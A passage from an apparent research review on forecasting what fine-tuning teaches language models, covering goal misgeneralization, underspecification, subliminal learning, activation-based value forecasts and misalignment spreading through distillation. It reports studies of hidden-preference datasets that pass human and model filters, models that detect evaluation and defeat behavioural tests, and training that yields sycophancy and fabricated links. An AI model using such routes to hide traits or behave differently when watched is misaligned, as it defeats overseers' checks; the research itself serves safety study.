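*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar construction for classifiers that output a set of possible labels and guarantee, for each class, that the set rarely omits it when it is the correct label. Two target distributions have the same inputs, but in one of them a class also appears in an unexpected region. A method valid for both must include that class in its label sets throughout the region, even when the class never occurs there.

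Developers usually know which rule they meant, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. To use it on the museum's questions, somebody has to apply the rule to at least some of them, which produces labels, or put it into a form that a program can use, such as written contrast pairs. A hundred labels for randomly chosen museum questions would easily distinguish 60% from 100%, but they would not show how the model behaves elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can detect evaluation, no finite behavioural test can distinguish two hypotheses about its alignment that predict the same behaviour on every tested input but different behaviour on others.

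### CoinRun

The impossibility argument matters in practice because training can favour a rule other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent must get past obstacles and monsters and is rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally still ran to the end, and it did so consistently across random seeds.

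The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the wall". Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and those values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Anyone using the critic as a label-free signal of the agent's goal would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

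In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training does not determine whether colour or shape should count, so whether choosing the gem is a success or a failure depends only on what the designer intended.

### Copies that differ only by chance

In CoinRun, training settled on the same wrong rule each time, but in other cases the rule a model learns depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

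The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a probe set that includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, although guessing would give 50%. The held-out scores could not have revealed this. However, the difference between the copies may be detectable in other ways. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the copies that did well on this part of HANS and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

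Comparing the copies' answers would have given a warning here, because a copy that is right 0% of the time and one that is right 66% of the time disagree on 66% of the pairs. But it would not have given a warning on passive pairs such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers". No copy was right on more than 4% of these, so any two copies must agree on at least 92% of them. That is about as often as they agreed on held-out MNLI examples (93%), where they were mostly right.

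*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models can behave very differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the standard test was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images.

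Broad pretraining did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from a single checkpoint, pretrained on 300 million images. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Two copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth, so an estimator that assumes calibration carries over must be wrong about at least one of them.

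Li and colleagues' midtraining experiments showed that alignment data can be underspecified in the same way. A signal computed from the fine-tuning data alone would miss the influence of midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) confirms this influence but concludes that midtraining is not a complete fix for gaps in the later training data. Midtraining was less effective when its documents only described a behaviour and no training stage included examples of it.

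### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

When a task is underspecified, a model that uses the right rule can still have the best in-distribution accuracy. Sometimes the two conflict, because a misleading feature helps on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the ink would lower its in-distribution accuracy, but new patients' photographs may have no marks.

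In such cases, ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), using Camelyon17, a set of tumour slides from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten seeds each and for between one and ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, further epochs raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On two of these, stopping training at the epoch with the best ID accuracy, a common practice, gave lower OOD accuracy than stopping at another epoch would have.

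Earlier surveys had reported no inverse relations. Teney and colleagues think the surveys missed them because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They say it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are.

Mislabelled training data can also make out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fall as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading cue for the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the models had memorized every example, models with higher ID accuracy had lower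 OOD accuracy. Stopping before full memorization, or otherwise limiting the fit, restored a positive but weaker relation. In a simulation with a linear classifier, adding more data with noisy labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

The explanation is that a model needs irrelevant features to memorize wrong labels. These features do little harm until the distribution shifts. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the shift turns a positive classification negative with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

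Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest score before the shift. If k grows while the other quantities stay fixed, this probability approaches 1.

An estimator that starts from ID accuracy can rank such models in the wrong order. Neither team tested chat models, but alignment fine-tuning data also contain mistaken labels and misleading cues.

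### What each signal assumes

The estimators still worked well on many datasets. The impossibility argument applies only when we assume nothing, and real shifts and training methods have regularities. A developer considering a signal should therefore ask which regularity it depends on, and whether that regularity plausibly holds for the new inputs.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. If we assume this, we can estimate the new error rate by giving each labelled training example the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), so an input that has become twice as common counts twice. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this to cases where some training labels are missing, under further assumptions. The weighting also requires the training data to cover all the new inputs. In the museum example, no training request mentions a weapon harmlessly,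 so p_S(x) is zero for such requests and the weight is undefined.

| Signal | Main assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted training errors | Correct labels stay the same, and training covers the new inputs | Museum questions about weapons |
| Average confidence | Calibration carries over | Eye images from a new camera |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | The share of inputs below the threshold still matches the error rate | Classifiers that confidently use sex as a cue for hair colour |
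| Agreement between copies | Copies make different mistakes | Passive sentences in HANS |
| Calibration runs | The new shift resembles earlier ones | New kinds of animal within known classes |

The last row comes from an experiment by Garg and colleagues on animal photographs. Difference of confidences was off by 24.4 points on average when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of animal. Fitting a correction on other, labeled shifts reduced the error to 13.3 points, but ATC was off by only 10.2 points without one. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that, after controlling for ID performance, good results on one OOD test set can go with good or bad results on another. Success on one shift is therefore weak evidence about the next.

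Some assumptions concern the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. This tendency is hard to know in advance, but developers can make it matter less by adding training examples that separate the rules. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to follow them anywhere. However, a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a cue until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. Changing the learning method can also help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training in the test levels without reward information.

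### What early training can reveal

Some uncertainty about a fine-tuning run disappears as the run proceeds, and some remains however long the developer watches. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, separate the two. Let R be the run's final score and I_c everything known after c steps of trial training, including facts about the model and data that were available from the start. I_∞ stands for the complete course of training. The expected squared error of the best possible prediction is

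L(c) = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)].

The intrinsic limit is the part that does not depend on c, so no amount of trial training can reduce it. The rest is the optimization variance, which shrinks as c grows.

The 100 BERT copies illustrate optimization variance. Before training, the best forecast of a copy's accuracy on the doctor-and-lawyer pairs is the average, 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. This spread comes entirely from the starting weights and the order of the data, so observing the run could in principle remove the uncertainty. The museum example illustrates an intrinsic limit, because the final score is 60% or 100% depending on the developer's intention. If both are equally likely, the best prediction is 80%, and its expected squared error is 20² = 400 even after the whole run has been observed.

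Optimization variance also has a limit on how fast it can fall. Luo and colleagues show that, once training has settled into a stable phase, it shrinks no faster than K·c^(−α), where K and α depend on the task and the training method. Suppose K is 400 and the variance follows this curve exactly. With α = 1, the typical error from this source is 2 points after 100 steps. With α = 0.5, it is still over 6 points after 100 steps and takes 10,000 steps to reach 2. If a step of trial training costs a developer as much as an increase of q in squared error, the best place to stop is

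c* = (αK/q)^(1/(α+1)).

For q = 0.01, this is 200 steps with α = 1 and about 740 with α = 0.5.

To test the framework, Luo and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task and each length of trial training, and measured how much the results varied between runs. For sentiment classification, the uncertainty vanished almost immediately, so facts about the model and data were nearly enough to make a prediction. For grade-school mathematics problems, the uncertainty stayed level for long stretches of training, and short trials gave unstable predictions. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, the uncertainty never fell below a high level. They caution that a task may change category with a different model or different training settings, and that their measure of spread is only a proxy for prediction error.

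They studied scores on the fine-tuned task, not alignment. The insecure-code runs of Betley and colleagues resemble the mathematics problems in that a trial of fewer than about 40 steps would have missed the growing probability of misaligned answers. For the museum's model, the error stays at 20 points however long the trial runs, until somebody specifies which questions the model should have answered.

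## Can the training data reveal, before training, what the model will learn from it?

Some datasets have effects that no reader would guess, so reading the data, or having another model read it, is the simplest way to predict what a model will learn but can fail. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's traits even when the outputs, such as sequences of numbers, are unrelated to those traits. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used training sets designed to instil a preference for pandas, the UK, New York City or Ronald Reagan. Human annotators and language models had removed every example that seemed related to the target, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the rest. After fine-tuning on the Reagan set, the open model Qwen3-14B mentioned Reagan in 98.4% of its answers about its favourite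 leader, up from 9.4%.

Two training examples that seem equally harmless to a reader may change the model in different ways, and the model's activations on them before fine-tuning might show how. Several teams have therefore tried to predict a dataset's effect from these activations.

### Projecting a dataset onto values

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried to predict how DPO changes the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Each query in their values test implicitly asks the model to choose between two of the 265 values. For each of the two, a judge model places the answer on a scale from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly in favour), and the value with the higher position wins. A Bradley–Terry model turns these wins into a score s for each value. It assumes that value i beats value j with probability

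e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

The researchers want to predict how much each score changes during training. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a vector for each training example that estimates the direction in which it pushes the model. For DPO, this is the activation on the chosen answer minus the activation on the rejected one. For SFT, it is the activation on the dataset's answer minus the activation on the answer that the starting model itself writes.
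2. Average these vectors over the dataset.
3. Build a vector for each value from the test's example answers, which range from strongly opposing the value to strongly favouring it.
4. Take the dot product of the dataset average with each value vector, and rank the values by the result.

Two variants change the first step. One uses the negative gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The other uses a text embedding model, a separate model that turns text into a vector, so its forecast does not depend on the starting model's activations.

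Suppose activations have only two dimensions and a DPO dataset contains three pairs, with activation differences of (−3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 0). The average is (−1, 1). Let the value vectors be (1, 0) for caution, (0, 1) for warmth and (−0.6, 0.8) for playfulness. The dot products are −1 for caution, 1 for warmth and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for playfulness, so the predicted order is playfulness, warmth, caution. If warmth instead rises most, followed by playfulness and then caution, the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

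The method predicts only a ranking, so the negative number for caution does not mean that caution will fall. Value vectors can share a component unrelated to any particular value, for instance because the answers that favour a value tend to be longer. If we add the same vector (2, 0) to all three value vectors, every dot product drops by 2, so all three become negative but their order stays the same.

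For Olmo's DPO stage, Sun and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. The forecast requires a list of values and example answers for each one, which Claude Opus 4 wrote in this case, but no judged answers from the trained model and no calibration runs.

Sun, Conmy and Engels later applied the three variants to more models and datasets and describe the results as somewhat inconclusive, though most correlations were positive. Activation differences gave the most consistent signal and worked best for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for SFT. An exception was a dataset of buggy code, which made some safety-related values decline. The embeddings could not predict the decline because the text was about ordinary programming, but activation differences gave a moderate correlation.

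The method also worked about as well with 1% of a dataset as with all of it, which suggests that the values were spread throughout the data. The forecast therefore takes little compute, but a trait taught by one example in a thousand would hardly affect the average, and a small sample might contain no examples of it.

### One trait behind many values

The 265 values do not change independently. For each value, the researchers calculated a refusal score, the share of refusals among the example answers that favour it most. Respect for intellectual property has a high score, for example, because the model often shows it by declining a request. Most of the change in Olmo's values during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse, and Sun and colleagues think their method is probably just detecting this simpler trait. If so, the correlation of 0.741 should count as something closer to one successful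 prediction than to 265.

One successful prediction would still be useful. A developer can use the dataset average to predict whether refusals will become more or less common, but cannot use refusal scores for this because they are fixed before training. In some of the later tests, the method also ranked the values better than refusal scores did.

To reduce the influence of refusals, the team rewrote the test with less provocative queries and example answers that contained no refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the refusal scores from the old test, though less strongly. The researchers infer that a broader safety trait links the values. Three harmful datasets, which gave bad advice on finance, medicine and sport, also pointed in nearly the same direction when plotted along the two main axes of the value vectors. A developer could therefore forecast fairly reliably whether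 a dataset makes a model safer or less safe, but the predicted order of the other values would be less reliable.

### When the average misleads

The method failed on HH-Harmless, a set of preference pairs in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers suggested that training would make the model safer, but it made the model less safe. The researchers' explanation is that the model's own answers were much safer than the chosen ones. On an invented safety scale, the rejected answer might score 1, the chosen answer 3 and the model's own answer 8. The method measures an increase of 2, but imitating the chosen answer would lower the model's score by 5. A developer can look for this problem before training by having the model answer the same prompts, which takes some computation but no labels.

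The method already uses the model's own answers for SFT, but it failed on both of Olmo's SFT stages. These answers may be a poor reference point if the starting model is a base model, or if training is strong enough to overwrite most of the model's earlier behaviour.

Another experiment shows that the data alone do not determine how training changes the model. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO dataset, which reverses every activation difference and therefore the predicted ranking. Training on the swapped version, which favoured refusals, changed the model more, and more predictably, than training on the original. If only the data mattered, the two changes would have been equal and opposite. The researchers infer that it was easier to make this checkpoint safer than to reverse its earlier safety training.

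Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to average over the dataset. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of user conversations, made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection, so examples that push in opposite directions do seem to cancel out, at least partly. But fine-tuning on only the half that opposed the overall trend produced changes that were smaller and harder to predict.

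An average also explains why a model learns a behaviour even when some training examples oppose it, which data attribution does not. Attribution methods score each training example by its influence on a given output. After DPO, Olmo had started to affirm the delusions of a user with psychosis. The example with the highest score for this behaviour favoured compliance over refusal, but the example with the lowest score favoured refusal.

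### Searching for traits that nobody listed

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to do without a list of traits. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. Nobody chooses the features in advance, but many correspond to something recognizable, such as stock refusal phrases or discussions of scripture.

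The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the SFT part of Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3, and used the autoencoder to examine the DPO part before training on it. Their more accurate method works as follows:

1. Group features that tend to be active together.
2. Group the preference pairs by the features that occur in either answer, ignoring which answer is the chosen one.
3. For each pair, give a feature +1 if it occurs only in the chosen answer, −1 if it occurs only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Average these numbers over each feature group.
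4. For each combination of a data group and a feature group, subtract the average outside the data group from the average inside it.

Suppose the refusal features average −0.3 in pairs about dangerous requests and +0.1 in all other pairs. The difference is −0.4, so the data favour compliance with dangerous requests in particular. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer, which would make many features look desirable. The team also splits the data in half and keeps only differences that have the same sign in both halves.

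To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and measured how the features had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes (R² = 0.9). A second method first groups the prompts and then looks for features that the data favour in answers to each group. This method explained 58% of the variance. The researchers had expected a lower figure because many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

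The prompts in this test came from Dolci, so the 90% shows that the method predicts behaviour on familiar inputs. The prediction and the outcome also use features from the same autoencoder. Other experiments address bad generalization more directly. The method had found many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. The team saw the same decline in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Refusals of harmless requests also became rarer, which fits Sun and colleagues' conclusion that DPO on this data mainly lowered Olmo's tendency to refuse.

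The prompt-based method produced some stranger hypotheses. Dolci seemed to teach models to flatter users with speculative ideas about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognize questions from well-known benchmarks, and add links to answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after DPO, and nearly all the links were made up. However, the team chose these hypotheses from the high-scoring ones, so we can't calculate how often the method raises false alarms.

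The physics example also shows that such a forecast can be narrow. The model already scored high on general sycophancy benchmarks before DPO, and DPO changed those scores only slightly. A developer who read the physics finding as a warning about sycophancy in general would have expected a larger change.

In the fan fiction case, the researchers removed the matching examples from the DPO data, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found many more similar examples in the data from earlier stages of Olmo's training. They suggest that other DPO examples, perhaps about ordinary fan fiction, amplified what the model had already learned. As with the midtraining experiments of Li and colleagues, a forecast based only on the latest dataset can miss the influence of earlier ones.

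A developer who finds an unwanted concept can also try to stop the model from learning it. In reward shaping, the training reward r becomes r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues used this to encourage refusals of harmful requests, and it gave more consistent improvement across the four models than the other methods they tried. It worked less well for narrow behaviours. For each of the four strange behaviours, their best intervention reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable.

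The approach doesn't require anyone to name the trait beforehand, but it does require a trained autoencoder, a language model to describe the groups, and people to pick out the worrying descriptions from a long list.

### Simulating the effect of training

Wang and colleagues try to imitate training instead of interpreting the data. They run the training examples through the starting model, record the activation at each example's last token, and average these activations separately for every layer. They then ask the starting model test questions while adding the average h to its normal activations a:

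ã = a + α · h,

where α sets the strength. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the prediction for the fine-tuned model. For the panda data, this took about 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-14B, compared with about 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows give the share of answers that mention the target, and the other rows give the share of answers to attack prompts that are unsafe.

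| Training data | Before | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Hidden preference for Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 40.8% | 41.9% | 47.3% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 40.8% | 44.9% | 52.1% |
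| Secure code | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise, but of 13 points rather than the actual 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered that preference, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general, which the added average does not reproduce. The starting model's activations did favour the words "New York City" more on the New York data than on ordinary data, so the signal was present in the data even though the preference fell.

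All four datasets in the lower half made the model less safe, even though two consisted of harmless instructions and one of secure code. The method predicted this each time, but the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rates is −0.6, so its ranking would have misled a developer trying to choose the safest dataset.

Part of the problem is that someone who does not yet know the outcome has no clear way to choose α. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and used the best result as their prediction. For the two instruction datasets, they report the results for α = 2, although α = 1 would have given 43.3% and 46.9%, closer to the actual rates. With α = 3, the unsafe rate fell to about 1% or less, because such a strong push makes the model write repetitive nonsense.

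It is also somewhat unclear what adding the average does. For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting it (α = −2) raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did, though we would expect a push away from the data to lower the rate. Adding random vectors did lower it, to 35.7%, so not every disturbance raises the rate.

To use the method, one must already suspect a particular trait and have questions that would bring it out and a way to score the answers. Searching for the word "panda" is enough to score answers about favourite animals, but scoring answers for safety requires a judge model. The judge scores the starting model's answers, so no training is needed, but its scores are still judgements on the new distribution. The preference datasets also consisted entirely of examples that carried the hidden preference. In that setting, four examples were enough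 to raise the forecast for Reagan from 9.4% to 15.6%. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures with ordinary data, which are harder and more realistic.

Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of test prompts. Averaging over the whole dataset would shrink the signal from those rewritten answers to a twentieth of its size.

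### Similar tasks and similar topics

A developer may also want to know where a behaviour will appear. They could compare the training data with the inputs the model will receive in use, but two datasets can be similar in different ways. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a prompt from the task it sets. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and wrote aligned and misaligned answers for all twelve combinations. They then fine-tuned a model on the misaligned answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve.

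Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user what to do. The researchers found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could vary topic and task similarity independently. A measure of dataset similarity that mostly reflects topic, as text embeddings might, could therefore mispredict where misalignment will spread.

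How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers also depends on the prompt. A question about a risky investment leaves more room for a harmful but sensible-sounding answer than a request to summarize a mathematical text. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt leaves as low, medium or high, using the prompt alone. Fine-tuned models tended to give more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings. These ratings are machine judgements about the new inputs, but a developer needs only one per prompt and can reuse it for every model.

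How far misalignment spreads also depends on what the starting model has learned. In a small model pretrained on artificial data, misalignment spread further across topics when the model was already good at the task. Increasing the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% raised the spread to other topics from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but for the easiest task the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

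Similarity mattered much less for repairing a model. Fine-tuning on aligned answers from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

### The same data with a different teacher

Developers often train a model by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. In the version closest to SFT, the student reads a fixed set of answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The answers and the probabilities can then come from different sources, which let Askin and colleagues separate the effects of the two.

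They took two misaligned teachers based on Qwen3-14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad summaries of sports texts. Each taught a student on answers from both sources:

| Teacher | Source of the answers | Misaligned answers from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
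| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher made a difference of 35 to 40 points, while changing the answers made less than 4. The teacher also determined which topics and tasks were most affected. A signal computed from the answers and the starting model would be identical in the first and third rows, so it could not predict the difference between them.

The data affected the amount of misalignment more when the team also changed the prompts. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained students on a broad set of everyday prompts, after filtering out any misaligned answers. On average, 71.5% of the students' answers to test prompts were misaligned. The figure was 28.0% when the training data was mathematics problems with the teachers' solutions, and 21.8% with correct solutions from the dataset itself, compared with 6.7% for the original model. No misaligned model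 had written the dataset's solutions, but a misaligned teacher had supplied the probabilities, so a developer could read all the training text without finding the cause.

In on-policy distillation, there are no answers to inspect before training because the student writes them as training proceeds. The teacher supplies only the probability of each token in those answers. Misalignment still passed to the Llama students, averaging 67.2% on the everyday prompts. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing misaligned answers during training did not change the result. A developer planning this kind of training can run the prompts through the starting model in advance, but would learn more from testing the teacher.

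## Does similarity inside the model predict which behaviours change together?

A developer who forecasts from training data has to make a new forecast for every dataset. But if a model represents two behaviours similarly, training one may tend to change the other, whatever the training examples look like. Liu and colleagues tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They tried to predict how training a model to follow one value changes how well it follows the others, a task they call alignment generalization prediction.

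### Training on one value at a time

The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, answering without moralizing, and fixing only the bug the user asked about. The researchers started from 211 rules and dropped those that were vague, were hard to recognize in a single conversation, or had no opposite that a model would write. They dropped most rules about extreme risks for the last reason, so the results provide little evidence about the most dangerous failures.

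The team fine-tuned four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on one value at a time. For SFT, they generated 5,000 example answers per value. For DPO, they collected 4,000 preference pairs per value in which one answer clearly followed the value better. Public preference data contained enough such pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. This produced 264 SFT models and 196 DPO models. The comparisons below use only the 49 values that both methods cover.

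To test them, the researchers used about 11,000 scenarios in which two values favour different replies. In one, a gardener wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, although the advice online is contradictory. A judge model scored how well each reply followed each value. The average for a value is the model's adherence, from 0 to 1. If a is the adherence before training and a′ the adherence after it, the effect of the training is

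(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and

(a′ − a) / a if it falls.

When adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, training has closed half of the remaining gap to 1, so the effect is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. When it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model has lost half of its adherence, so the effect is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Using a separate formula for falls keeps every effect between −1 and 1. Under the first formula, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 would score −9 and distort any average.

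Each combination of model and method gives a matrix of effects, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values. Training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap on the trained value on average, but it also had large side effects. For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 in absolute size on other values. The worst side effect was −0.79, which means that training on one value removed about four fifths of the model's adherence to another.

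### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these matrices from the models as they were before single-value training. They compared five ways of turning a value into a vector. All except the first use a set of prompts, each with one answer that supports the value and one that opposes it, both written by the base model.

| Representation | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Description | A text embedding model converts the value's definition into a vector |
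| Behaviour text | The same embedding model converts the answers, and we subtract opposing from supporting |
| Persona vector | The model's average activation on supporting answers minus its average on opposing ones |
| Gradient | The average gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations |
| Weights | Fine-tune one copy on supporting and one on opposing answers, and subtract the weights |

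For every pair of values, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of their vectors. They calculated the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the effects in the matrix, excluding each value's effect on itself. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, while descriptions reached 0.05, barely better than guessing. Embedding the example answers instead of the definition helped a lot, but not as much as using activations.

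Two values on the list suggest why definitions are a poor guide to which behaviours change together. One is to acknowledge uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact, and the other is to answer well-established questions without unnecessary hedging. Their definitions concern the same subject, but training a model on one could easily make it worse at the other.

Even a perfect similarity measure could not reach a correlation of 1, because training effects depend on direction and similarity doesn't. For example, training a model to be tactful might make it much less blunt, while training it to be blunt might make it only slightly less tactful. To measure how much this matters, the team made each matrix symmetric and correlated it with the original, which gave an average correlation of 0.89. The asymmetry therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, and better representations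 could in principle get much closer to 1.

The forecast needs a list of values, example answers, and a judge model to filter those answers. It needs neither the training data nor judgements of the fine-tuned models, so a developer can make it before collecting any training data. Computing persona vectors from the actual DPO pairs raised the correlation only slightly, and the difference was not significant. With gradients, using the pairs lowered the correlation. But two datasets meant to teach the same value get the same forecast, even if one has a flaw that projecting the dataset onto value vectors might reveal.

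The matrix from another model is probably a better predictor than any of the five representations, but measuring it requires 49 calibration runs with judged outcomes. Across the eight combinations of model and training method, the matrices had an average correlation of 0.76 with each other. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.94 for two models trained with the same method, and between 0.58 and 0.69 for different methods. Some of this agreement may arise because all the models shared the same test scenarios and judge, and because some values may improve after almost any training.

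### What a correlation of 0.45 permits

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on one value and wants to know which of the other 65 this will harm most. We can estimate how useful the similarities are by assuming that similarity and effect are jointly normal with a Spearman correlation of 0.45, and that this holds for the chosen value.

Given two side effects, the developer would put them in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. To find the worst tenth of the side effects, six or seven values, the developer could test the values least similar to the trained one first:

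| Values tested, least similar first | Share of the worst tenth found |
|---|---|
| 10% (6 or 7 values) | 30% |
| 21% (about 14) | 50% |
| 63% (about 41) | 90% |

Testing in random order would find 10%, 21% and 63%. So the similarities are useful when a developer can run only a few tests, because the first few will find about three times as many serious problems as random testing would. But a developer who wants to catch nearly all serious side effects still has to test most of the values.

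The developer also needs some judged runs to tell whether a similarity of 0.2 means adherence will rise, stay the same or fall. And real alignment training usually teaches many values at once, from much messier data than the single-value sets.

### Sets of values that fit together

Liu and colleagues did one experiment in which they trained a model on several values at once. They defined the coherence of a set of values as the average cosine similarity between them, and predicted that training on a coherent set would make the model's adherence to those values more resistant to pressure. They chose 64 sets of six values and trained Qwen-3-8B on each set with DPO.

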